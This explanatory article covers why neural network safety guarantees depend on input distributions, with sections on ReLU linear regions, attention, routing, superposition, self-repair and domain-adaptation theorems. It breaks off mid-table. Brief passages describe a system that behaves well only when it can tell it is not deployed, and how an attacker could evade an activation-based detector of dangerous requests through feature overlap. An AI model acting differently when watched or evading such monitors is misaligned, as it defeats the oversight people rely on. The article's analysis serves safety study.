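# How neural networks compute differently on different inputs, and what this does to safety guarantees

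## What a safety guarantee promises and what it assumes about the inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The network then turns each new input, such as a photograph, a sensor reading or a user's question, into an output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the calculation still depends on the input. Developers use such networks in cars, hospitals and chatbots, and want to know in advance that the networks will behave safely there. Nobody can test every possible input, so developers rely on evidence about some inputs and reasons for extending it to the rest.

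A safety guarantee is a claim about how a system will behave. A complete one states which inputs it covers, how much confidence it deserves and what it assumes. The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions about the inputs, which are easy to overlook.

### The network, its inputs and its risk

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard description of a network as layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The outputs of these functions are the network's activations.

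A small example from the survey has two input numbers feeding three nodes. The weights on the first input are 4, 0 and −1, those on the second are 1, −2 and 1, and the added constants are all zero. The input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1, and so the activations 1, 0 and 1. With the same weights, the input (1, 0) produces the sums 4, 0 and −1, and so the activations 4, 0 and 0. Stacking such layers gives the whole network, a function f that maps an input x to an output f(x).

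An input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. Training has one, testing has one, and so does deployment, the use of the system outside training and testing. Suppose that a loss function ℓ scores how bad an output is, given the right answer y. The risk of the network on a distribution P is then its expected loss when inputs and right answers come from P:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

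If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the risk is the failure rate. Questions to a chatbot seldom have one right answer, so a judgement of whether the reply was acceptable replaces y.

A network's risk depends on the input distribution P, so the same weights can give a tiny risk on one distribution and a large risk on another. Developers usually cannot compute R(f, P) exactly, because that would take the whole population of inputs. Instead, they compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a finite sample, and hope that it is close to R(f, P).

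### How the inputs can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which developers trained or tested a system and the distribution of inputs it later receives. Inputs from the original distribution are called in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are called out-of-distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, classifies shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

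In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier was not trained on drawings. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. When an illness spreads, for instance, more of a clinic's patients have it, but its symptoms are unchanged. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. The ordinary name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so a translation that is correct in one region can be wrong in another.

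Covariate shift is the main worry for safety guarantees, and it can be drastic without anyone noticing. One textbook describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by differences in age, hormone levels and diet, but the result would have meant little for the older men the test was for.

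Deploying a model can also cause a shift by itself. In another of the textbook's examples, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. The lender starts to favor applicants in Oxfords, and soon all applicants own them because doing so helps them get a loan.

Without an assumption about how the old and new distributions are related, nothing learned on one carries over to the other. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every label of "cat" changes to "dog". No method could detect this change from the pictures alone. So every guarantee that covers unexamined inputs assumes something about how they relate to the examined ones.

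### What ten thousand clean tests show

If a developer tests a system on 10,000 inputs and it never fails, its failure rate may still be above zero, but there is a limit to how high it can plausibly be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains the calculation to surgeons. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is very close to 3/n when n is above about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

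Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, these records were compatible with a rate of up to 4 such outcomes per 1,000 operations, or up to 120 per 1,000.

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%. But the older agent causes such a reaction in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts from that knowledge ends up 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using such knowledge openly instead of reporting the worst case. This is good advice where a well-understood predecessor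 exists, but the conclusion then depends on how closely the new agent resembles the old one, and it still assumes that the next patient will be like the first 167.

That assumption has two halves, usually stated together as "independent and identically distributed", or IID. Independence means that the outcome of one trial carries no information about the next. Suppose the 10,000 tests are really 100 questions, each in 100 wordings, and the system either handles a question in every wording or fails it in every wording. Then there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Real language models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, because wording does affect their answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second model rewrote each harmful query 25 times. The probability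 of a harmful answer moved with small changes that kept the meaning, so a result for one wording was a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

The other half, identical distribution, means that test inputs and later inputs come from the same source in the same proportions. Suppose a network reads medical scans correctly except for those from one make of scanner, on which it always fails. If those scans make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but 1 in 10 inputs at a hospital that owns the scanner, the network's error rate rises from 0.001% in testing to 10% at the hospital.

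The chance that 10,000 independent test inputs include none of the bad scans is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. So the test will probably find no failures, and the developer will correctly report that the failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The true rate on the test distribution is 0.001%, but in the hospital the system fails 10% of the time, more than 300 times the reported bound. The bound applies only to the test distribution, and the hospital's scans come from a different one, although the right reading of each scan has not changed.

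Running about 300,000 more tests of the same sort would give a 95% chance of including at least one bad scan. Thirty scans picked at random from the hospital's own files would expose the fault with about the same probability.

A developer who knows how the proportions will change can correct for it. Dive into Deep Learning describes the standard method, which weights each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the original sample. So if no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in testing. With k equal to 10, the clean test still guarantees a failure rate below 0.3%. For the scanner, k is 10,000 and the bound is 300%, which guarantees nothing. If some kind of input occurs in use but never in testing, the ratio is infinite.

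An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong warns that catastrophic behaviour that is very rare on the original inputs can become probable as the input distribution shifts. It also describes a more troubling case, in which part of a system can tell training from deployment and behaves well until a wrong answer would have real consequences. The system would then fail on inputs that reveal it is deployed, and ordinary testing would include hardly any of these.

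Even without a shift in inputs, a low failure rate may not be low enough. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures daily. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour under repeated sampling, even if it has not done so yet, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting failures, but it assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it would not have helped with the scanner.

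### Four kinds of evidence

Test statistics are the most common evidence for safety. They assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution the system meets in use, or from one close enough that the difference can be bounded. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often make this assumption, which engineers call the closed-world assumption, about their training, test and run-time data.

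A verification method tries to prove that a network has a precisely stated property for every input in a stated region, and it may return a counterexample if the property fails. A typical property is local robustness, which means that no image that differs from a given photograph by less than a fixed amount receives a different label. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds however the distribution of inputs within the region changes, even if an opponent picks the worst one. A certificate that covered the bad scanner's images would have been worth more than any number of clean tests. But someone has to describe both the region and the property mathematically, and the certificate gives no assurance outside the region. The images close to a given photograph are easy to describe mathematically, while "every request for medical advice" is not. Verification also takes a lot of computation. When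 Huang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, verification methods either worked only on small networks or gave approximate answers.

Another approach is to study how the network computes its outputs. Researchers may isolate a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces most of its behaviour on a chosen task, or train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from the network's activations. Developers already use such tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token, or piece of text, it produces. Understanding a mechanism might help researchers explain the network's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. But activations exist only while the network is processing an input, so researchers have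 to find circuits and train probes on a particular set of inputs. If they rely on the results for other inputs, they assume that the same mechanism operates there and that the same pattern of activations still means the same thing.

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in one structured argument. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). By the standard definition it quotes, the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch for an advanced general-purpose model, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The scope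 covers who has access to the model and how, and it limits how much the model can be improved before the developer must write a new case.

A safety case states its assumption about inputs in its scope. For a self-driving car, engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, and Hodge and colleagues say explicitly that no one may presume the guarantees hold outside it. Their example is a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it, and the detector may still not have learned that sign. A declared scope can therefore include untested inputs. The scope is harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot because, as Buhl and colleagues note, it will often be wide release to many users with open-ended purposes. A safety case is also no stronger than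 its evidence. If its central evidence is a clean test, it inherits the test's assumption about the distribution, although it requires the developer to write that assumption down where a reviewer can challenge it.

Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. AI developers are only starting to use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

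People disagree about how much any of this evidence is worth on unfamiliar inputs. Some argue that testing cannot establish that a model is safe on such inputs, others that mathematical proof can, others that broader training removes most of the problem, and others that monitors can catch unfamiliar inputs during use. Their disagreements depend largely on four factual questions: whether a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, whether detectors that read activations still work when the inputs change, whether safety training (training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and act as its developer intends) carries over to inputs it did not cover, and whether test inputs resemble the inputs met in use.

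## How one set of weights computes different things on different inputs

In the three-node example from the previous section, the two inputs activated different nodes, so different weights affected the output. Large networks contain several kinds of component whose effect also depends on the input, and these work in different ways.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

For a given input, each ReLU in a network is either on, when its sum is positive, or off, when it outputs zero. A network with one layer of such nodes computes

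f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where D(x) is a grid of switches, with a 1 for every node that is on and a 0 for every node that is off. Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂, but the input sets D(x). As long as no switch flips, the network is a linear function, which only multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds a constant. When a switch flips, a different linear function takes over.

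Two nodes are enough to show the effect. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1).

| Input | Nodes that are on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | neither | 0 | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | the first | x | 1 |
| above 1 | both | 2 − x | −1 |

Suppose a developer wants a network that returns its input unchanged, and tests this one on 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1. It passes every test, but above 1 its output falls as the input rises. An input of 3 gives −1, and the error grows with larger inputs. The second node was off in every test, so its weight of −2 had no effect on the results.

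The inputs that share one pattern of switches form a region. Regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it. The network is so simple within a region that a few calculations can determine its behaviour on every input in that region. Verification methods for ReLU networks use this, but the large number of regions makes verification difficult.

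Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how large the number can get. A network with N nodes has at most 2ᴺ regions, because each region needs its own on/off pattern. (The example has three regions out of a possible four, since no number is both above 1 and below 0.) They also proved that a network with n₀ inputs and L layers, with nᵢ nodes in layer i and at least n₀ nodes in every layer, can reach at least

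(⌊n₁/n₀⌋ × ⌊n₂/n₀⌋ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋)^{n₀} × Σⱼ C(n_L, j), with j running from 0 to n₀.

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j things out of n. For a network with a single input and ten layers of two nodes each, the formula gives 1,536 regions. With all 20 nodes in one layer, the maximum is 21.

Depth makes this difference because layers can fold the input. The example function is a simple fold, which sends both 0.3 and 1.7 to 0.3. A later layer treats these two inputs identically, so any pattern it computes appears twice in the input space. Another fold doubles the number of copies again. Montúfar and colleagues suggest that this repetition might help deep networks perform well on unseen inputs, because the pieces of the function are not independent. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam,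 2017) later tightened the bounds and gave a method for counting the regions of a particular network exactly.

These results describe what some choice of weights can achieve, but training may never find such weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added slight random noise to the weights of a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 nodes, and most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had already pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never destroys a region, so networks with very many regions are not isolated points in weight space. But they acknowledged that the chance of finding one might be very small.

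Hanin and Rolnick then counted regions in networks that they trained to recognise handwritten digits. Along a straight line through the input space, the number of regions started close to the number of nodes and stayed close throughout training, dipping slightly at first and then recovering. They explain that a node adds a boundary wherever its sum crosses zero, and that neither random starting weights nor ordinary training tends to make the sum cross zero many times along one line.

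In a companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained a network to memorise random labels for random points, a task that should benefit from having many regions. The network had two inputs and three layers of 32 nodes. Theory predicted about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training, and training raised the count only by a small factor. By the formula of Montúfar and colleagues, the same architecture can have almost 35 million regions.

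"Surprisingly few" regions can still be a lot when the input has many dimensions. The predicted number grows roughly as the number of nodes raised to the power of the number of input dimensions. There are 2 input dimensions in this experiment and 784 in a small picture of a digit. If a network has fewer nodes than input dimensions, the theorem's upper bound on the number of regions per unit of volume is 2ᴺ, where N is the number of nodes, and this rules out almost nothing. The regions are also narrow. In the digit networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, or 0.002 to 0.008 for a network with 192 nodes. Two pictures of different digits are much further apart than that.

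So nearly every new picture probably falls in a region that no training picture occupied. Yet these networks classified 95% to 98% of unseen test digits correctly. Entering a new region is therefore normal and usually harmless. For safety, the number of regions matters less than how much the linear function changes from one region to the next, which the count does not measure.

### Attention and routing

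Most modern language models are transformers, which combine information from different parts of a text through an operation called attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. An attention head, one of many units that work side by side in each layer, multiplies this vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

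where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. For the current token, the head multiplies its query with the key of each token to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values under these weights.

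Suppose the head attends to only two tokens, and the keys and values are single numbers, so that d = 1. The two tokens have keys 1 and 0 and values 10 and 20. If the current token's query is 2, the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 11.2. If a different current token has the query −2, the weights swap and the output is 18.8. The learned matrices and the two tokens are the same in both cases, but the query changes how much each value contributes to the output.

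Adding text can have a similar effect. If the query is 2 and a third token with a key of 2 is added, that token scores 4 and gets 87% of the weight. The first token's share falls from 88% to 12%, although its key and value are unchanged. Likewise, the weight a head in a chatbot gives to a safety instruction at the start of a conversation depends on the text that follows it.

Attention weights vary smoothly with the input, so a transformer has no regions with one fixed linear function each. But we can still write what the model does to one particular text as a linear function. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for several open models with up to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He ran each model on a text and froze the quantities that make it nonlinear: the attention weights, the scaling factors in its normalisation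 steps, and the gates. A gate is a number by which the network multiplies part of a layer's output, and it plays a role similar to the ReLU's switch. The remaining operations are linear, and multiplying the resulting matrices by the input vectors reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision.

The result is exact only for the text used to compute it. Golden had to compute new matrices for every text, and the matrices for one text fail even on inputs very close to it. A ReLU network, by contrast, keeps the same linear function throughout a region of inputs.

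Mixture-of-experts models leave some of their weights unused on each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that computes a score for each expert from the token's vector. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. If the router selects 2 of 8 experts, there are 28 possible pairs in each layer. A model with 32 such layers has about 10⁴⁶ possible paths for a single token, though it will not use them all equally.

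Routing can change abruptly. Suppose the scores for experts A, B and C are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the layer runs the top two. If a slight change in wording raises C's score to 1.11, the layer runs A and C instead. B's share of the total weight drops from almost half (48%, if the layer applies a softmax to the two selected scores) to zero. The output may still hardly change if B and C have learned to do similar things with this kind of token. But if the layer sends no test token to an expert, the tests give no evidence about that expert's weights, just as the tests between 0 and 1 gave none about the second node.

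### Superposition

Researchers often describe a network's activations in terms of features, properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this is a question about chemistry". In the simplest picture, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A layer with 1,000 nodes can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store many more features than this by using directions that are not all at right angles. Researchers are still studying how closely large models fit this picture, but its consequences are easy to calculate.

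Take three features and a layer with only two nodes. The best arrangement spaces the directions evenly, 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later layer can measure a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. This gives the feature's strength minus half the combined strength of the other two features. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

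| Features present, at strength 1 | Activations | Measured strength of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Two nodes store three features without error if the features occur one at a time. When two occur together, each comes out at half strength, and when all three occur together, they cancel out.

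This is why superposition works well on inputs where features seldom occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then an input with feature 1 also has another feature only about 2% of the time. Suppose feature 1 marks a dangerous request, and a detector raises an alarm when feature 1's measured strength is above 0.75. The detector catches 98% of dangerous requests. If the input distribution shifts so that feature 2 always accompanies feature 1, it catches none of them, although neither feature is new and no weight has changed. An attacker who knew about the overlap could add feature 2 to evade the detector.

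More crowded arrangements can also make an absent feature appear present. With five features in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and each feature that is present adds 0.31 to the measured strength of each neighbour. An absent feature therefore measures 0.62 when both its neighbours are present.

Testing each feature separately would miss all of these errors. A developer would have to test combinations of features, and even if only pairs mattered, 10,000 features would form about 50 million pairs.

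### Normalisation and self-repair

A transformer builds its output as a running total, called the residual stream, to which each attention head and other component adds a vector. At several points the network normalises the total, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, by dividing it by a measure of its size. Each component's effect on the result therefore depends on everything else in the total.

For example, suppose one component adds 3 in the same direction on every input, and another adds a varying amount at right angles to it. When the second adds 4, the total has length 5, so the first component's contribution after normalisation is 3/5 = 0.6. When the second adds nothing, the length is 3 and the first component's contribution rises to 1. When the second adds 12, the first component's contribution falls to about 0.24.

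Researchers came across self-repair when they tried to measure the importance of attention heads by removing them. In self-repair, the rest of the network makes up for some of the missing head's effect. A head's direct effect is how much its output adds straight to the score of the correct next token, ignoring anything later components do with that output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares this with how far the score falls after replacing the head's output with what it produced on an unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for 0.3.

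In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, tests on a million tokens of training data found self-repair for many attention heads. Other model families and sizes showed it too. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model predicted better without the head.

Some of it came from normalisation alone. If nothing else responds to the removal, the change in the correct token's score is

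Δ = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect),

where S and S′ are the sizes by which LayerNorm divides before and after the removal. A head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the total, so removing it makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies whatever is left. Suppose the score is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the removal takes away a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

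In one head of the smaller Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of the tokens where the head mattered most. In that model's last attention layer, only LayerNorm can compensate for a missing head. Averaged over several models and many layers, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn that the 30% figure should be read as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. The raw values were so extreme that they had to cap each token's share between 0% and 100%, and they say the result could almost as well mean that LayerNorm's repair exceeds the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

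Other repair came from individual neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. When the head is removed, these neurons cancel less because there is less to cancel. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so the neurons responsible for the repair differed between texts.

Self-repair is limited evidence about ordinary inputs, because removing a head can create internal activations that no real text would produce. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that many cases of self-repair are side effects of this, after first assuming that it was a purposeful mechanism. Normalisation, however, applies to every input, so a component's measured importance on one set of texts depends on what else is active on those texts and may not hold on others.

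### Changed activations, changed algorithm, changed behaviour

All of these mechanisms make a network "compute differently" on different inputs, but the phrase can mean that the activations change, that the algorithm changes, or that the behaviour changes. People often argue from one of these claims to another as if they were the same.

Activations change with almost every change of input, and this is not a concern by itself. A pocket calculator also has different numbers in its circuits when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 4 and 5.

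A network's algorithm changes between inputs if a different rule leads from input to output. Golden's matrices differ for every text, but this doesn't show that the algorithm changes, because a single rule can also be written as multiplication by something that depends on the input. Squaring, for example, multiplies 3 by 3 and 5 by 5. Different on/off patterns in a ReLU network don't prove that the algorithm changes either. Hanin and Rolnick show that neighbouring regions can share the same linear function, for instance when a whole layer is off, though most regions have their own.

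Whether the algorithm has changed also depends on the level of description. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) is a single formula for all inputs. Someone who has seen only inputs between 0 and 1 would describe it as "return x", and under that description the rule changes above 1, where the function returns 2 − x. Every network likewise runs one algorithm in the trivial sense that its full list of weights specifies what it does on every input. It is more useful to ask whether a shorter description that fits one set of inputs also fits another.

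Behaviour means the output, or the part of it that a guarantee is about. It can stay the same when the algorithm changes. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by their shape in some photographs and by the surrounding grass in others. Both rules give the right label for cows in fields, so testing only on those photographs would not reveal which rule the classifier used, even though the grass rule fails when the cow is on a beach.

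Behaviour can also go wrong when the algorithm stays the same. A filter that blocks every request containing the word "bomb" applies one rule to all inputs, but it passes a request for bomb-making instructions if the writer says "explosive device" instead. So knowing whether a network switches mechanisms is not enough to tell whether it is safe on unfamiliar inputs. Switching does, however, weaken any safety argument that assumes a mechanism found on some inputs also operates on others. Researchers investigate how often large models switch by comparing the circuits behind the same task on different inputs.

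## The view that testing cannot vouch for unfamiliar inputs

The developer of the scan reader in the first section ran 10,000 clean tests and still missed a fault that affected a tenth of a hospital's scans. A better test might have caught that fault, but there is a more general argument that no test on one input distribution can bound the failure rate on another unless the developer adds an assumption that the test can't check. The argument rests on several theorems and on experiments in which researchers trained the same network many times.

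### The error of the best rule for both settings

The standard theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then has to work for a new user, whose email is different. The filter is a rule f that labels each message 0 or 1. It belongs to a class of rules H, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute with different weights. For every rule in H,

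R(f, new) ≤ R(f, old) + D + λ.

R(f, old) is the error rate on the old inputs, which ordinary testing estimates. D is a measure of how much the inputs have changed. To find it, take any two rules in H and compare how often they disagree on the old inputs with how often they disagree on the new ones. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules. The last term is the combined error of the best single rule for both settings:

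λ = the minimum, over all rules g in H, of R(g, old) + R(g, new).

To prove the bound, let g be the rule that achieves this minimum. Wherever f is wrong on a new input, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so f's error rate on the new inputs is at most g's error rate there plus their disagreement rate. By the definition of D, they disagree on the new inputs at most D more often than on the old ones. On the old inputs they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound. If a filter is wrong on 1% of the old email, D is 4% and λ is 2%, the filter is wrong on at most 7% of the new email.

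A developer can estimate D without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the more the inputs differ. But the estimate needs a margin for sampling error, and this margin grows with the richness of H. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, the developer would need about 80 billion unlabelled inputs from each setting to bring the margin below 0.1.

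Unlabelled inputs, however many there are, are not enough to estimate λ, because it includes an error rate on the new inputs, which can't be computed without the right answers. Yet a large λ is enough to guarantee that any filter in H that does well on the old email does badly on the new. Every rule in H has a combined error of at least λ, so if λ is 60%, a filter that is wrong on 1% of the old email must be wrong on at least 59% of the new user's email.

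*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three ingredients in the field's main bounds, and warns that adaptation may fail even when the divergence between the inputs is zero. Some engineers have tried to shrink the divergence by training a network to represent old and new inputs in the same way. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the lowest joint error possible with one such network's representation was much higher than with an ordinary pre-trained network's. So a method that reduces the divergence D may increase the lowest possible joint error λ.

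### Why a cleverer method does not help

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no learning method can do without a small λ, which the upper bound alone could not establish because it may be loose. They considered learners that receive labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new. Even under covariate shift, where the right answer for any given input stays the same, no such learner is guaranteed to succeed when only one of D and λ is small.

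One of their examples uses evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The odd-numbered points are the old inputs, whose right answer is always 0, and the even-numbered points are the new inputs, whose right answer is always 1. H contains the threshold rules, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Old and new inputs alternate along the line, so D is tiny, and it shrinks further as the points move closer together. Covariate shift also holds, because no point has two different right answers. But a threshold rule that is right on all the old inputs outputs 0 on nearly all the new ones, so it gets nearly all of them wrong. λ is close to 1 here, and only a label from an even-numbered point could reveal this.

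The example is artificial, but it shows that the covariate shift assumption rules out very little. When there are far more possible inputs than anyone can sample, as with photographs or chatbot conversations, the same input hardly ever appears in both settings, so almost any set of right answers is compatible with the assumption. The paper also casts doubt on the standard correction for a shift, which reweights the old examples. It describes pairs of tasks that a learner can't distinguish using the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly harms it on the other.

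*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies cases with very strong assumptions about how the two settings are related. Even under these assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new setting, which are often easy to collect, and the learner then needs no more labelled examples than in ordinary learning.

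Labels from the new setting help most. If 300 randomly chosen inputs from the new setting produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate there below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever D and λ are. Testing therefore remains useful, but the theorems show that tests on old inputs cannot replace tests on new ones without further assumptions. The new inputs may not exist before deployment, or may keep changing after it.

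### Equal test scores, different rules

For large networks, λ is probably small, because they can compute so many different functions that some choice of weights does well on both old and new inputs. But some pairs of these networks agree on every old input and disagree on most of the new ones, so D is close to its maximum and the bound guarantees nothing. This would matter little if training never produced such pairs.

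D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training procedures are often underspecified, meaning that they could return many different models that perform about equally well on the training distribution. Which of these models a procedure returns depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. The two-node network in the previous section is an extreme case, because it would have passed the same tests whatever weight its second node had.

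The problem also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues describe a standard epidemic model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and D₀ is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D₀. This is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D₀ is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D₀ is 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second.

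McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an especially large effect in language models. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to classify whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples from the training distribution, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will classify this as an implication. On examples of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

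In later work, Juneja and colleagues compared the weights of these 100 models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on the shortcut examples used syntax, while the rest treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two groups were also in separate low-loss regions of weight space. The models had therefore learned different rules, which the ordinary test could not reveal.

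The effect is smaller in image recognition, but still clear. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also took BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection, and gave 30 copies their final training on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on heavily distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

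| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

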